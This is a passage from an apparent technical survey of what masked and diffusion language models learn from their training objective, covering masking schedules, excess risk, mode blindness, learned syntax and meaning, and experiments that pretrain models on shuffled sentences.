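With ten alternatives per symbol, each higher level of the grammar requires ten times as many texts. For networks trained on the grammar, the amount of data needed grew as predicted. Those networks corrected random substitutions instead of filling in masks, so the formula does not directly measure masked prediction, but the English experiment shows the same progression. A model that relies on nearby words early in training may not yet have seen enough text to learn the weaker long-range patterns.

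### When nearby words are the right evidence

A preference for nearby words isn't necessarily a mistake, because in real language they usually do carry most of the information. Let $X$ be the hidden word, $N$ the visible words near it and $F$ the visible words further away. If a model uses only the nearby words, but uses them perfectly, its average loss exceeds the best possible loss by

$$I(X; F \mid N) = H(X \mid N) - H(X \mid N, F),$$

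where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the hidden word. This is the information that the distant words add once the nearby ones are known. If it is zero, ignoring the distant words is exactly right. If it is positive, the model is leaving evidence unused, and its rule is a shortcut.

Suppose the blank in "___ Kong" is "Hong" 95% of the time and "King" otherwise, and that the rest of the passage always makes clear which. A model that uses only the word "Kong" should give "Hong" a probability of 0.95, and its average loss on these blanks will be about 0.20. That prediction is fine in an article about Asian stock markets but badly wrong in a review of a film about a giant ape, where the distant words would have corrected it. Yet if one blank in 10,000 is of this kind, using the whole passage lowers the average loss across all blanks by only 0.00002, so training does very little to push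 the model towards using it.

By this standard, LLaDA and Dream fall short in the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues. The ten useful examples determine the rule equally well wherever they appear, so a model with the correct statistics would be equally accurate at every distance. The gradients that Hong and colleagues measured are harder to interpret, because even a model that used every word perfectly would learn most from the nearest ones.

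Artificial languages can separate a model's own bias from the statistics of its training text. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built languages in which nearby symbols give no information about each other. They generated several independent streams of symbols, each with its own three-symbol patterns, and interleaved them so that the next symbol in a pattern always came several places later. In the hardest of the eight languages, any run of nine symbols was completely random. For comparison, they also made a version of each language with the same streams placed end to end, which kept the patterns together.

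GPT-2, a left-to-right model, eventually came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on every language, but it learned the interleaved versions much more slowly, and the delay grew with the distance. DeBERTa-v3, a masked model, learned both versions at about the same speed. Masked prediction therefore doesn't necessarily produce a strong preference for nearby text when nothing in the data favours it. This suggests that much of LLaDA's preference comes from the language it trained on.

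The evidence for that is still weak. These languages have six symbols and a single kind of pattern. DeBERTa-v3 also differs from GPT-2 in keeping word positions separate from word identities throughout the network. This difference may matter more than the masking, because BERT and RoBERTa are also masked models and failed to learn the languages at all.

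## What does a low masking loss guarantee?

Even a perfect model can't bring its masking loss down to zero, because many blanks have more than one reasonable answer. A better measure of what a model has learned is its excess risk, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss that any model could reach. Let $p$ be the true distribution of texts and $q$ the model's. $M$ again stands for the hidden positions, and the mask schedule decides how often each $M$ comes up. Then

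$$\text{excess risk} = \mathbb{E}_{M,\,x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M}) \,\|\, q(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M})\big)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using $q$'s probabilities when $p$'s are the right ones. Like all the losses so far, it is measured in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm. The excess risk is zero only if the model gives exactly the right probabilities for every blank the schedule can produce.

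Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for English, so researchers can't calculate the excess risk from a training curve. The excess risk is also an average, so it can be small even when a model makes large errors on rare blanks such as "___ Kong".

### Right about the blanks, wrong about the texts

Cai and Shi proved that a model with a tiny excess risk can still have the wrong distribution over whole texts.

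Suppose half of all texts are computer code and half are prose. A model has learned each kind perfectly, except that it treats code as 90% of all text. If the blank is in the middle of a Python function, this mistake makes almost no difference, because the visible text already shows that the passage is code. If everything is hidden, the model has only its mistaken 90% to go on, and the cost is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

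Between these extremes, the extra loss depends on how clearly the visible words reveal the kind of text. The table covers the case where they give a single clue, which points to the right kind with the probability shown.

| Probability that the clue is right | Excess risk in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% (as good as nothing visible) | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.034 |
| 99.9% | 0.0035 |

The model's total error is 0.51 nats in every row. This is the sum of the error in the probabilities it gives to the visible words and the error in those it gives to the hidden words once the visible ones are known. The masking loss includes only the error on the hidden words. As the clue improves, nearly all of the error moves to the visible words, where training can't correct it.

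Cai and Shi call this mode blindness, a mode being a distinct kind of text. Their main theorem assumes that neither mode is very rare and that the chance of mistaking one for the other shrinks exponentially as more tokens become visible. Let $q_\lambda$ be a model that is right about everything within each mode but gives the first mode a weight of $\lambda$. If every mask leaves at least $v$ tokens visible, and $v$ is large enough for the second assumption to apply, then

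$$\text{excess risk}(q_\lambda) \le C e^{-cv}$$

for every $\lambda$ in a wide range around the true weight. The constants $C$ and $c$ depend on the data but not on the length of the texts. So the weight can be badly wrong while the excess risk is too small to measure.

Cai and Shi also showed how this affects training, using artificial sequences of 63 two-valued symbols with two equally common modes. They trained only the mode weight, starting from 0.4. With 31 symbols always visible, the weight reached only 0.400006 after 100,000 steps. When 10% of the examples had only one visible symbol, the error halved in 776 steps.

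Real text is probably less extreme. Cai and Shi trained classifiers to tell code from prose, and German from English, using excerpts of different lengths. Between 12 and 256 tokens, doubling the length roughly halved the remaining uncertainty, which is much slower than exponential decline. But these classifiers were simple, and better ones might reach certainty with shorter excerpts.

The model in the example could understand code and prose perfectly well, because mode blindness isn't a failure to learn what sentences mean. The error appears when the model has to write from a row of blanks and produces code nine times out of ten. This error also shows that a low loss is weak evidence about anything the visible words already determine.

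### Schedules that sometimes hide almost everything

The remedy is to include masks that leave the kind of text, or mode, unclear. Suppose that, with probability $\pi$, the schedule leaves too few tokens visible to determine the mode. Cai and Shi proved that the error in the mode weight is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\pi}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess risk. This result covers only models that are correct within each mode.

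A schedule that sometimes hides the whole text gives a guarantee for any model and any data. When everything is hidden, the loss directly measures the model's distribution over whole texts. If this happens with probability $\pi_0$ and the excess risk is $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's is at most $\varepsilon/\pi_0$. The model's probability for any set of texts is therefore off by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2\pi_0)}$. With an excess risk of 0.0002 and everything hidden 1% of the time, the error is at most 10 percentage points. Cai and Shi also proved that a schedule that never hides everything can't give this kind of guarantee for all data.

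This guarantee requires a loss that scores all the hidden tokens jointly, but BERT's loss adds up a separate term for each token. If everything is hidden, a model can minimise this loss by assigning each word a probability equal to its overall frequency at each position, even though text sampled from that model would be gibberish. BERT's masking schedule doesn't provide the guarantee either, because it always leaves about 85% of the positions unselected.

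LLaDA's loss also has a separate term for each token, but its $1/t$ weight makes it an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole texts. Its excess is therefore an upper bound on the KL divergence for whole texts, so treating code as 90% of all text would add at least 0.51 nats per text to LLaDA's loss. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.0005 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook in a training curve. The bell-shaped schedule of Hong and colleagues has no such weight, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

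### A task in which no small group of tokens helps

Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a task where a few visible tokens are never enough to fill a blank. Each example in the $k$-parity task is a row of random entries, each 1 or −1, followed by the product of $k$ of them. The positions of those $k$ entries are secret. The main experiment used 20 random entries and the product of six of them.

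The six secret entries and their product form a group of seven. Any six of them determine the seventh, but five or fewer give no information about it. No single entry predicts another the way "Kuala" predicts "Lumpur", so a network has to find the rule or memorise the training examples.

A network trained only to predict the product first memorised the training examples. It soon got all of them right but stayed at 50% accuracy on new ones for a long time before it generalised, a pattern known as grokking. When Huang and Mirzasoleiman instead trained a network to restore randomly hidden entries, its accuracy on training and new examples rose almost together.

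Their explanation divides the masks into two types. If exactly one of the seven related entries is hidden, the network can work it out. Under any other mask, the visible entries don't determine the hidden ones, and the best prediction is zero, midway between the two possible values. Training on such masks pushes the network's output towards zero whenever the evidence is insufficient, which discourages memorised answers. At masking rate $t$, the proportion of solvable masks is

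$$(k+1)\,t\,(1-t)^k.$$

For $k = 6$, this peaks at 40% when $t = 1/7$ and drops to 5% when $t = 1/2$. Huang and Mirzasoleiman drew masking rates uniformly between zero and an upper limit. The theory predicts that a limit of 0.246 is best. Learning was fastest with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, and slower and less stable with 0.1 and 0.4.

This is good evidence that masked training can favour a rule over memorisation, although masking wasn't the only difference between the networks. The masked network also learned to predict the six secret inputs, which gave it more ways to discover the rule. More importantly, parity, unlike language, has no shortcut that works most of the time, so the experiment can't show whether masked training would favour a deeper rule over a collocation that already fills 95% of the blanks correctly.

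Huang and Mirzasoleiman then tried restricted masking rates on text. With 50-million-parameter models, training only on rates near 50% reduced the test loss from 3.88 to as low as 3.62, even though the test covered all rates. An 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with rates between 45% and 55% scored 43.0% on ARC-Easy, compared with 34.2% when trained on the full range.

The narrow range did worst, however, when the model had to write out an answer. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it gave 73.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, while the full range gave 76.8% and masking rates between 50% and 100% gave 78.5%. Perhaps a model that has to start from blanks needs practice with very little visible text. That would fit Cai and Shi's theory, but the experiment didn't measure mode weights, and Huang and Mirzasoleiman offer the simpler explanation that a few visible words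 of a solution can reveal the rest.

### When hidden parts reveal a topic

Under some conditions, predicting hidden text provably teaches a model something useful. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, considered a visible part $x_1$, a hidden part $x_2$ and a property $y$ that appears nowhere in the training data, such as the topic of an article. Suppose that once we know $y$, the visible part tells us nothing more about the hidden part. The best prediction of the hidden part is then

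$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1] = \sum_y P(y \mid x_1)\,\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid y].$$

Suppose the word "bank" makes up 2% of the words in financial articles and 0.1% of those in film reviews. A perfect predictor reads the first half of a text and predicts that "bank" will make up 1.05% of the hidden second half. This is midway between the two rates, so the predictor must be treating the topics as equally likely. A simple linear formula can recover the topic probabilities from its predictions, even though its training included no topic labels. The same method works with more than two topics, as long as the average word frequencies in the hidden half differ enough from topic to topic.

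Real text meets the condition only approximately. Lee and colleagues allow for this in a bound on the error of a linear predictor trained on $n$ labelled examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{dep}}^2 + \epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values that describe the hidden part, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the hidden part depends on the property. A badly trained model has a large $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$. $\epsilon_{\text{dep}}$ measures how strongly the visible and hidden parts still depend on each other after accounting for the property and a limited number of other background variables.

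In the theory, the term $\epsilon_{\text{dep}}$ accounts for shortcuts. "Kuala" predicts "Lumpur" whether the article is about finance or film, so a schedule that hides only "Lumpur" makes this term large, and a low masking loss then guarantees little about the topic. Lee and colleagues' text example avoids this problem by hiding half of a document and predicting how often each word occurs in that half, ignoring word order. The guarantee therefore covers the text's topic but not details such as who did what to whom.

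### From word statistics to grammar

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, focused more on the direct links between words. They first tested a popular explanation for BERT's success, that some blanks happen to resemble later tasks. For instance, filling in "I ___ this movie" with "like" or "hate" is close to judging whether a review is positive.

They continued BERT's pretraining on texts from three classification tasks, using only task-like blanks, only other blanks, or the usual random mixture, and then fine-tuned each model. The models trained on task-like blanks did best, but those trained on the random mixture performed much more like the ones trained without task-like blanks, which still beat BERT with no extra pretraining. Most of the benefit of random masking therefore came from blanks with no obvious connection to the task, like the one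 in "I like ___ movie".

Zhang and Hashimoto used conditional mutual information, $I(x_i; x_j \mid x_{\setminus\{i,j\}})$, to explain what a model learns from such blanks. This quantity measures how much one word helps to predict another when the rest of the sentence is visible. "Shares" and "bank" often appear together because both are common in financial news. If the rest of the sentence already makes the topic clear, the shared topic no longer helps to predict one word from the other, so the quantity reflects only any direct connection between them.

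Zhang and Hashimoto proved that an estimate of this quantity from a model's probabilities is off by at most the model's excess loss on the blank. A low excess loss therefore guarantees accurate links between individual words.

The proof doesn't show that these links have anything to do with grammar. To check, they calculated the links for 389 newspaper sentences of up to ten words, joined the words of each sentence into a tree using the strongest links, and compared these trees with ones drawn by linguists.

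| How the tree was built | Correct links |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.5% |
| From ordinary PMI | 33.9% |
| By joining neighbouring words | 54.1% |
| With a 2004 parser that learns without labels | 55.9% |
| From BERT's conditional mutual information | 58.7% |

The method beats joining neighbouring words by less than five points, so word order could explain much of its success. But it does far better on some longer-range relations. In a larger sample, it found 59% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, while joining neighbours found 30%. It did worse than joining neighbours within number expressions, where the correct links are nearly always between neighbours.

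BERT's statistics therefore contain some grammar. But these trees have no labels or directions, so "dog bites man" has the same tree as "man bites dog".

### Can text alone provide meaning?

All of these guarantees concern patterns in text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that however well a model learns such patterns, it can't learn meaning from them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises their argument that language models train only on form, the observable marks of language, whereas meaning is the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate. In their view, form alone doesn't determine this relation, so a model trained only on form can't learn it.

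If the argument works, it applies to BERT and LLaDA as fully as to any left-to-right model, because changing which words are hidden only gives the model more form. It also sets a higher standard than the behavioural definition of learned semantics used so far. On this view, a model could respond correctly to every change of meaning in a sentence and still have no grasp of what anyone meant. Philosophers distinguish an expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across uses, from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. The argument is more convincing for speaker meaning, since people can use the same words with many different intentions.

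In one of their thought experiments, Bender and Koller ask whether a system could work out what programs do by reading vast amounts of code without ever seeing a program run. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined the natural reply that code often contains tests of itself. A programmer who sets `x = 3` may add the line `assert x == 3`. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a reader can learn from them what the code does. Masked training can even hide the 3 and have the model predict it.

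Merrill and colleagues gave the learner more help than any real text could. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and the result is always correct. They proved that this is enough for the learner to represent an expression's value if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value as the expression. "2+6" and "4+4" lead to the same string, so that string's position can represent their shared value.

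The method fails when an expression's value depends on context, as with variables in code or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which a constant $M$ is a different number in each language, or infinite, and programs check whether some number $n$ is less than $M$. However many checks come out true, the learner can't tell a very large $M$ from an infinite one, so no program can learn the meanings in every language of the family from a finite number of questions.

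This is a strong result about exact understanding in the worst case, but it doesn't rule out a learner that is right about nearly everything people write. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language.

### Recovering entailment from what people choose to say

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) later reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* by assuming that the people who write texts follow certain rules. Under this assumption, they proved that the probabilities of texts can be used to determine whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation where the first is.

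In the simplest version, a speaker repeatedly chooses at random between stopping and saying any sentence they believe to be true. Suppose the only sentences are "Ann has two cats" and "Ann has a cat", and that Ann is equally likely to have no cats, one or two. If she has two, the speaker has three equally likely options at each step. The text "Ann has two cats. Ann has a cat." then has a probability of $1/3 \times 1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/27$, and so does "Ann has two cats" said twice. These probabilities are equal because "Ann has two cats" entails "Ann has a cat". The probabilities differ when "Ann has a cat" comes first. Saying it twice has a probability of about 0.12, while "Ann has a cat. Ann has two cats." has a probability of only 0.04.

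People don't really talk like this, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them, sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\text{end} \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(\text{end} \mid y)}.$$

Each side is the ratio of the chance of saying $y$ next to the chance of stopping. On the right, $y$ is a repetition, so it gives the listener no new information. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds no information on the left either, and the two ratios are equal.

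The theorem assumes that speakers believe what they say and avoid redundancy, and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. The last assumption is very hard to meet. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$. Simple models based on short word sequences partly recovered entailment on artificial texts written by ideal speakers.

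The assumption about redundancy was also too strong, because people often spell out or explain what they have already implied. When Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on neural language models in 2024, it detected entailment between natural sentences well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

These results weaken the claim that form carries no information about meaning, since form evidently carries traces of why people write what they do. They don't refute Bender and Koller on their own definition, because knowing which sentences follow from which differs from knowing what they refer to. Potts, Icard and colleagues took a similar middle position in the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They found no decisive reason to think either that such models could understand language or that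 they never could.

For masked models, the entailment result also depends on the masking schedule. The test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so the model must predict a sentence well when all of it is missing. BERT's schedule selects every token of a given ten-token sentence about once in 170 million passes, whereas a schedule that draws masking rates evenly between 0 and 1 does so once in 11 passes.

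## How much does a model lose when it is trained on scrambled sentences?

Shuffling the words of a sentence preserves which words occur together but removes almost all other information. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become indistinguishable. If masked prediction mostly teaches a model which words occur together, training it on shuffled sentences should do little harm.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this with a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa. They took 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia and shuffled the words in each sentence once, so that no word kept its original place. In other versions of the corpus, they shuffled runs of two, three or four words, keeping the words within each run in order. They pretrained a separate model on each version with the same settings, then fine-tuned all of them on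 normal text.

Control models showed how well a model could do without co-occurrence statistics. One was trained on a corpus of the same size, built by drawing words at random according to their overall frequency, so that neighbouring words were unrelated. Another had random weights and no pretraining.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled four-word runs | Shuffled words | Words drawn by frequency | Random weights |
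|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| PAWS (do two similar sentences mean the same?) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
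| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 52.5 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The CoLA scores are correlations with human judgements, multiplied by 100, and all the other scores are accuracies. Shuffling words lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points, shuffling four-word runs lowered it by 1.3, and drawing words by frequency lowered it by 18. Pretraining on shuffled words gave about five-sixths of the improvement over random weights that normal pretraining gave.

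The PAWS result is the most surprising in the table. PAWS sentence pairs share nearly all their words, as in "the train from Leeds to York" and "the train from York to Leeds", so the task should be very hard for a model that ignores word order. CoLA shows a larger loss, but the size of that loss is uncertain because scores varied so much between runs (the standard deviation for the normal model was 21 points).

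In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked prediction succeeds largely because models learn "higher-order" co-occurrence statistics, meaning which groups of words tend to appear in the same sentence, and not because they learn grammar. The success is "mostly" due to these statistics in one version of the abstract and "almost entirely" in the other.

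### Order learned during fine-tuning

A model that never saw normal word order in pretraining can still learn about it from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. To see how much this mattered, Sinha and colleagues shuffled those examples too and tested the models on normal sentences.

Accuracy hardly fell on QNLI or on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, so those tasks evidently depend very little on word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, most of all on PAWS, RTE and CoLA, although models could still get above 80% on MNLI and SST-2. The 89.7% on PAWS therefore means that a model can learn much of what it needs for that task from a modest number of labelled examples, not that word order is irrelevant to it.

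Another of their controls fits the co-occurrence explanation badly. They trained RoBERTa on normal text without position embeddings, the numbers added to each token to mark its place in the sequence, so the model had no information about word order. It still had access to all the co-occurrences in the corpus, yet it scored only 63.4% on MNLI and 57.2% on PAWS, about the same as a model with random weights.

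Part of the reason may be that most of these tasks pair two sentences, and a model without position embeddings can't tell which sentence a word belongs to. But this model also scored lower than the shuffled one on SST-2, which uses single sentences (83.2% versus 90.4%). Position embeddings were apparently useful even when the word order was scrambled in training.

### How word order leaks through a shuffle

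Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found an explanation in how the text was shuffled. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If "flightless" is split into "flight" and "less", those tokens stay together and in the right order wherever the word lands. A model can use them to learn what it means for one token to come just after another.

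Short sentences can also keep some of their word order when scrambled. There are only two ways to move every word of "dogs bite men" to a new position. "Bite men dogs" keeps the phrase "bite men", and "men dogs bite" keeps "dogs bite".

Information also leaks more subtly through sentence length. Some words, such as "thank", are especially common in short sentences, so knowing the word helps predict how far away the end of the sentence is.

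To separate the effects of these leaks, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller models on 100,000 sentences and compared the position embeddings they learned. When they shuffled the words before splitting them into tokens, the embeddings showed a regular pattern that depended on the distance between positions. Shuffling after splitting weakened the pattern but didn't remove it. The pattern disappeared when they drew every token from a single frequency list, and partly returned when they used separate lists for short and long sentences.

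That is good evidence that the shuffled text still contained information about order. We can't tell from it how much of the 82.6% on MNLI came from the leaks, because the small models were too weak to fine-tune on such tasks. The leaks are also mostly local. A model can learn from them to attend to neighbouring tokens, but it's hard to see how it could learn who did what to whom.

Ravishankar and colleagues also tried to read word order from the full-size models. They froze each model, gave it normal sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier got 80% right for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50%, which is chance, for the one without position embeddings. A similar test on the position of a single word explained 68%, 60% and 3% of the variation for the same three models.

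The first two models receive the position of every word as part of their input, so the classifier may only be recovering those positions. The figures show that the shuffled model preserves this information, but they don't show that it has learned anything about English word order.

### Tasks that need more than the right words

Ravishankar and colleagues gave a stronger reply to Sinha and colleagues by fine-tuning the same pretrained models on harder tasks, namely WinoGrande and most of SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE.

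| Task | Normal text | Shuffled words | Words drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choose a cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Words in Context (is a word used in the same sense?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| ReCoRD (fill in a name from a news story) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 |
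| Winograd schemas (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| WinoGrande (a larger set of such questions) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |

The shuffled model scored less than two points below the normal model on COPA and MultiRC, though the COPA result is weak evidence because even the normal model was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On ReCoRD, the shuffled model scored over 12 points lower. It did no better on the Winograd schemas than the model that had learned only word frequencies, and its lead over guessing on WinoGrande was less than half the normal model's. MultiRC and ReCoRD scores are F1, and the rest are accuracies.

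A Winograd schema from their discussion shows why. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" refers to Sid, because the person explaining is the one trying to convince. "Sid" and "Mark" are about equally likely to appear with the other words, so shuffling the sentence removes the evidence of who explained the theory to whom. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were also filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from simple word associations.

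How much a model loses from pretraining on shuffled sentences therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Sinha and colleagues themselves suggested that their results might reveal weaknesses in the tests. The table supports that reading and counts against their claim that masked-prediction models succeed on downstream tasks "almost entirely" because they model word co-occurrence statistics.

### What is left of grammar

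The results on grammar are harder to reconcile. Sinha and colleagues used several probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a frozen model's internal representations. They also used tests with no extra training, in which the model chooses between two words to fill a blank.

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled words | Words drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: grammatical links in newspaper sentences | 87.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
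| Probe: depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 36.0% | 40.2% | 32.5% |
| Probe: have two neighbouring words changed places? | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Blank: singular or plural verb, Wikipedia sentences | 91.2% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| Blank: grammatical or ungrammatical word, constructed pairs | 88.1% | 70.7% | 50.1% |

The model trained on words drawn by frequency, whose training sentences contained related words only by accident, did as well in the first row as shuffled training. The probe was trained on nearly 40,000 labelled sentences, so it probably learned much of the grammar from them. The first row is therefore weak evidence that shuffled training teaches a model most of English grammar.

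The blanks give a clearer answer. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", a model has to choose "are" over "is" because "keys" is the subject. After shuffling, the sentence contains one plural noun and two singular ones, and nothing shows which of them the verb belongs to. The shuffled model fell to 59%, not far above chance. (On another set, in which random words replace the original ones, it nearly matched the normal model, but only because the normal model itself managed just 68.7%.)

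In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested the shuffled model again with a simpler probe. The probe can only stretch, rotate and flatten the model's representations, and is trained to place grammatically linked words close together. It recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT and 76.2% from ModernBERT, but only 9.3% from the shuffled RoBERTa.

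That is about what a random tree would get. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links among $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so a random tree gets $2/n$ of the links right on average, or 9.1% for a 22-word sentence.

The result is suspiciously low. Zhang and Hashimoto found that joining each word to the next gets about half the links right in short newspaper sentences. If word positions can be read from the shuffled model as easily as Ravishankar and colleagues reported, this probe should have found at least some of those links. Vigneaux and colleagues also compared the shuffled model with BERT, rather than with the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues had trained on the same text in normal order. Probing that RoBERTa would help show whether the shuffling caused the low result.

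### Do shared contexts explain the benefit of pretraining?

Sinha and colleagues inferred the role of co-occurrence from how much performance remained after training on shuffled sentences. In *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, Chiang and Yogatama (2023) tested one version of the idea more directly. If shared contexts teach a model that "tasty" and "delicious" mean the same thing, it should need fewer labelled examples, because what it learns about one word also applies to the other.

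Chiang and Yogatama invented a language in which every meaning had two words, an A-word and a B-word. Two random processes, 1 and 2, generated sequences of meanings. In one pretraining corpus, either word could express a meaning in any sentence, so synonyms shared their contexts. In the other, sentences from process 1 used only A-words and sentences from process 2 used only B-words, so synonyms appeared in different contexts. The researchers trained a masked model on each corpus and fine-tuned both models to detect whether certain meanings appeared in a certain order.

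The model pretrained with shared contexts learned faster when half the labelled examples used A-words from process 1 and half used B-words from process 2, because it could treat the two halves as a single task. This supports the distributional hypothesis as an explanation of why pretrained models need fewer examples.

After fine-tuning on A-words alone, the model with shared contexts generalised to B-words to some extent, while the other model did not generalise to them at all. This ability faded as fine-tuning continued, unless a tenth of the examples contained B-words. When the words stayed the same and only the process behind the sentences changed, both pretrained models did better than one without pretraining. Shared contexts gave no further advantage in that case, so something else about masked prediction must have helped.

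Chiang and Yogatama then looked for the same effect in BERT, using SST-2 and MNLI. They replaced words with dictionary synonyms, and longer expressions with paraphrases made by translating them into German and back. They measured how much each replacement changed the fine-tuned model's answer. They also measured how differently BERT treated the two expressions before fine-tuning, by comparing its predictions for blanks such as "___ is tasty" and "___ is delicious". If fine-tuned models generalise because BERT has learned which expressions are equivalent, the two measurements should be strongly correlated. Their correlation was below 0.15 on both tasks, so one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

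I would not read this as a refutation of Sinha and colleagues.

Both invented corpora contained many co-occurrence patterns and differed only in whether synonyms shared their contexts. A single blank in a fixed template is also a crude measure of what BERT has learned about an expression, which lowers any correlation. The finding still counts against the simpler explanation that pretraining helps mainly by teaching models which words are synonyms.

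### When only order tells the subject from the object

A high score after shuffled pretraining shows that a model can do well on a benchmark without learning word order from its pretraining text, but a normally trained model may still represent word order. RoBERTa may reach 86.1% on MNLI partly by using grammar, even if a model pretrained on shuffled sentences can reach 82.6% without it.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave left-to-right models worked solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, with the words shuffled. The models still scored between 62% and 90%, compared with less than 3% when random words of similar frequency replaced the solutions. This is an extreme example of an undemanding task, because extracting an answer from a worked solution evidently requires little word order, regardless of how much the models know about it.

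To test whether a model represents word order, we need sentences in which the words alone give the wrong answer. Such sentences are rare. Given only "chef", "chopped" and "onion", a reader can guess that the chef did the chopping, and in experiments in English and Russian, people were good at guessing the subject of a sentence without seeing its word order.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore looked at the exceptions. They trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. They then divided the test nouns by whether the word alone, before the model had processed any context, suggested the right role.

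When a noun was typical of its role, such as a chef as the subject, the probes were accurate in every layer. For untypical nouns, such as an onion as the subject, they did badly in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. Because most nouns are typical, the overall average was high in every layer and hid this change.

But a model can use the surrounding words while ignoring their order, so Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The swap keeps the same words, so a model that used only co-occurrence would represent "onion" identically in both versions. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy, which means BERT must have been using word order to tell them apart.

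As a final control, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether approximate word position was enough to identify grammatical role. They scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. For untypical nouns, the probes were about as accurate as guessing. BERT's representation of grammatical role therefore depends on fairly exact word order. It could still rest on a simple rule, such as treating the noun just before the verb as the subject, which gives the right answer in most English sentences. Probes can also detect this information without showing that BERT uses it to fill in blanks.

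### Newer tests, and the effect of hiding more words

Other evidence suggests that normally trained models use word order to fill in blanks. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-R, in five languages. Fully scrambling the visible words reduced their accuracy on hidden words by 91% to 98%. This drop is much larger than the small losses on GLUE, though some of it may be due to unfamiliar input, since neither model had trained on scrambled text.

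How much a model needs word order also depends on how many words are missing. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, used an artificial language whose grammar let them calculate the correct probabilities for every blank. They did this twice, once from the visible words in order and once from the same words without their order.

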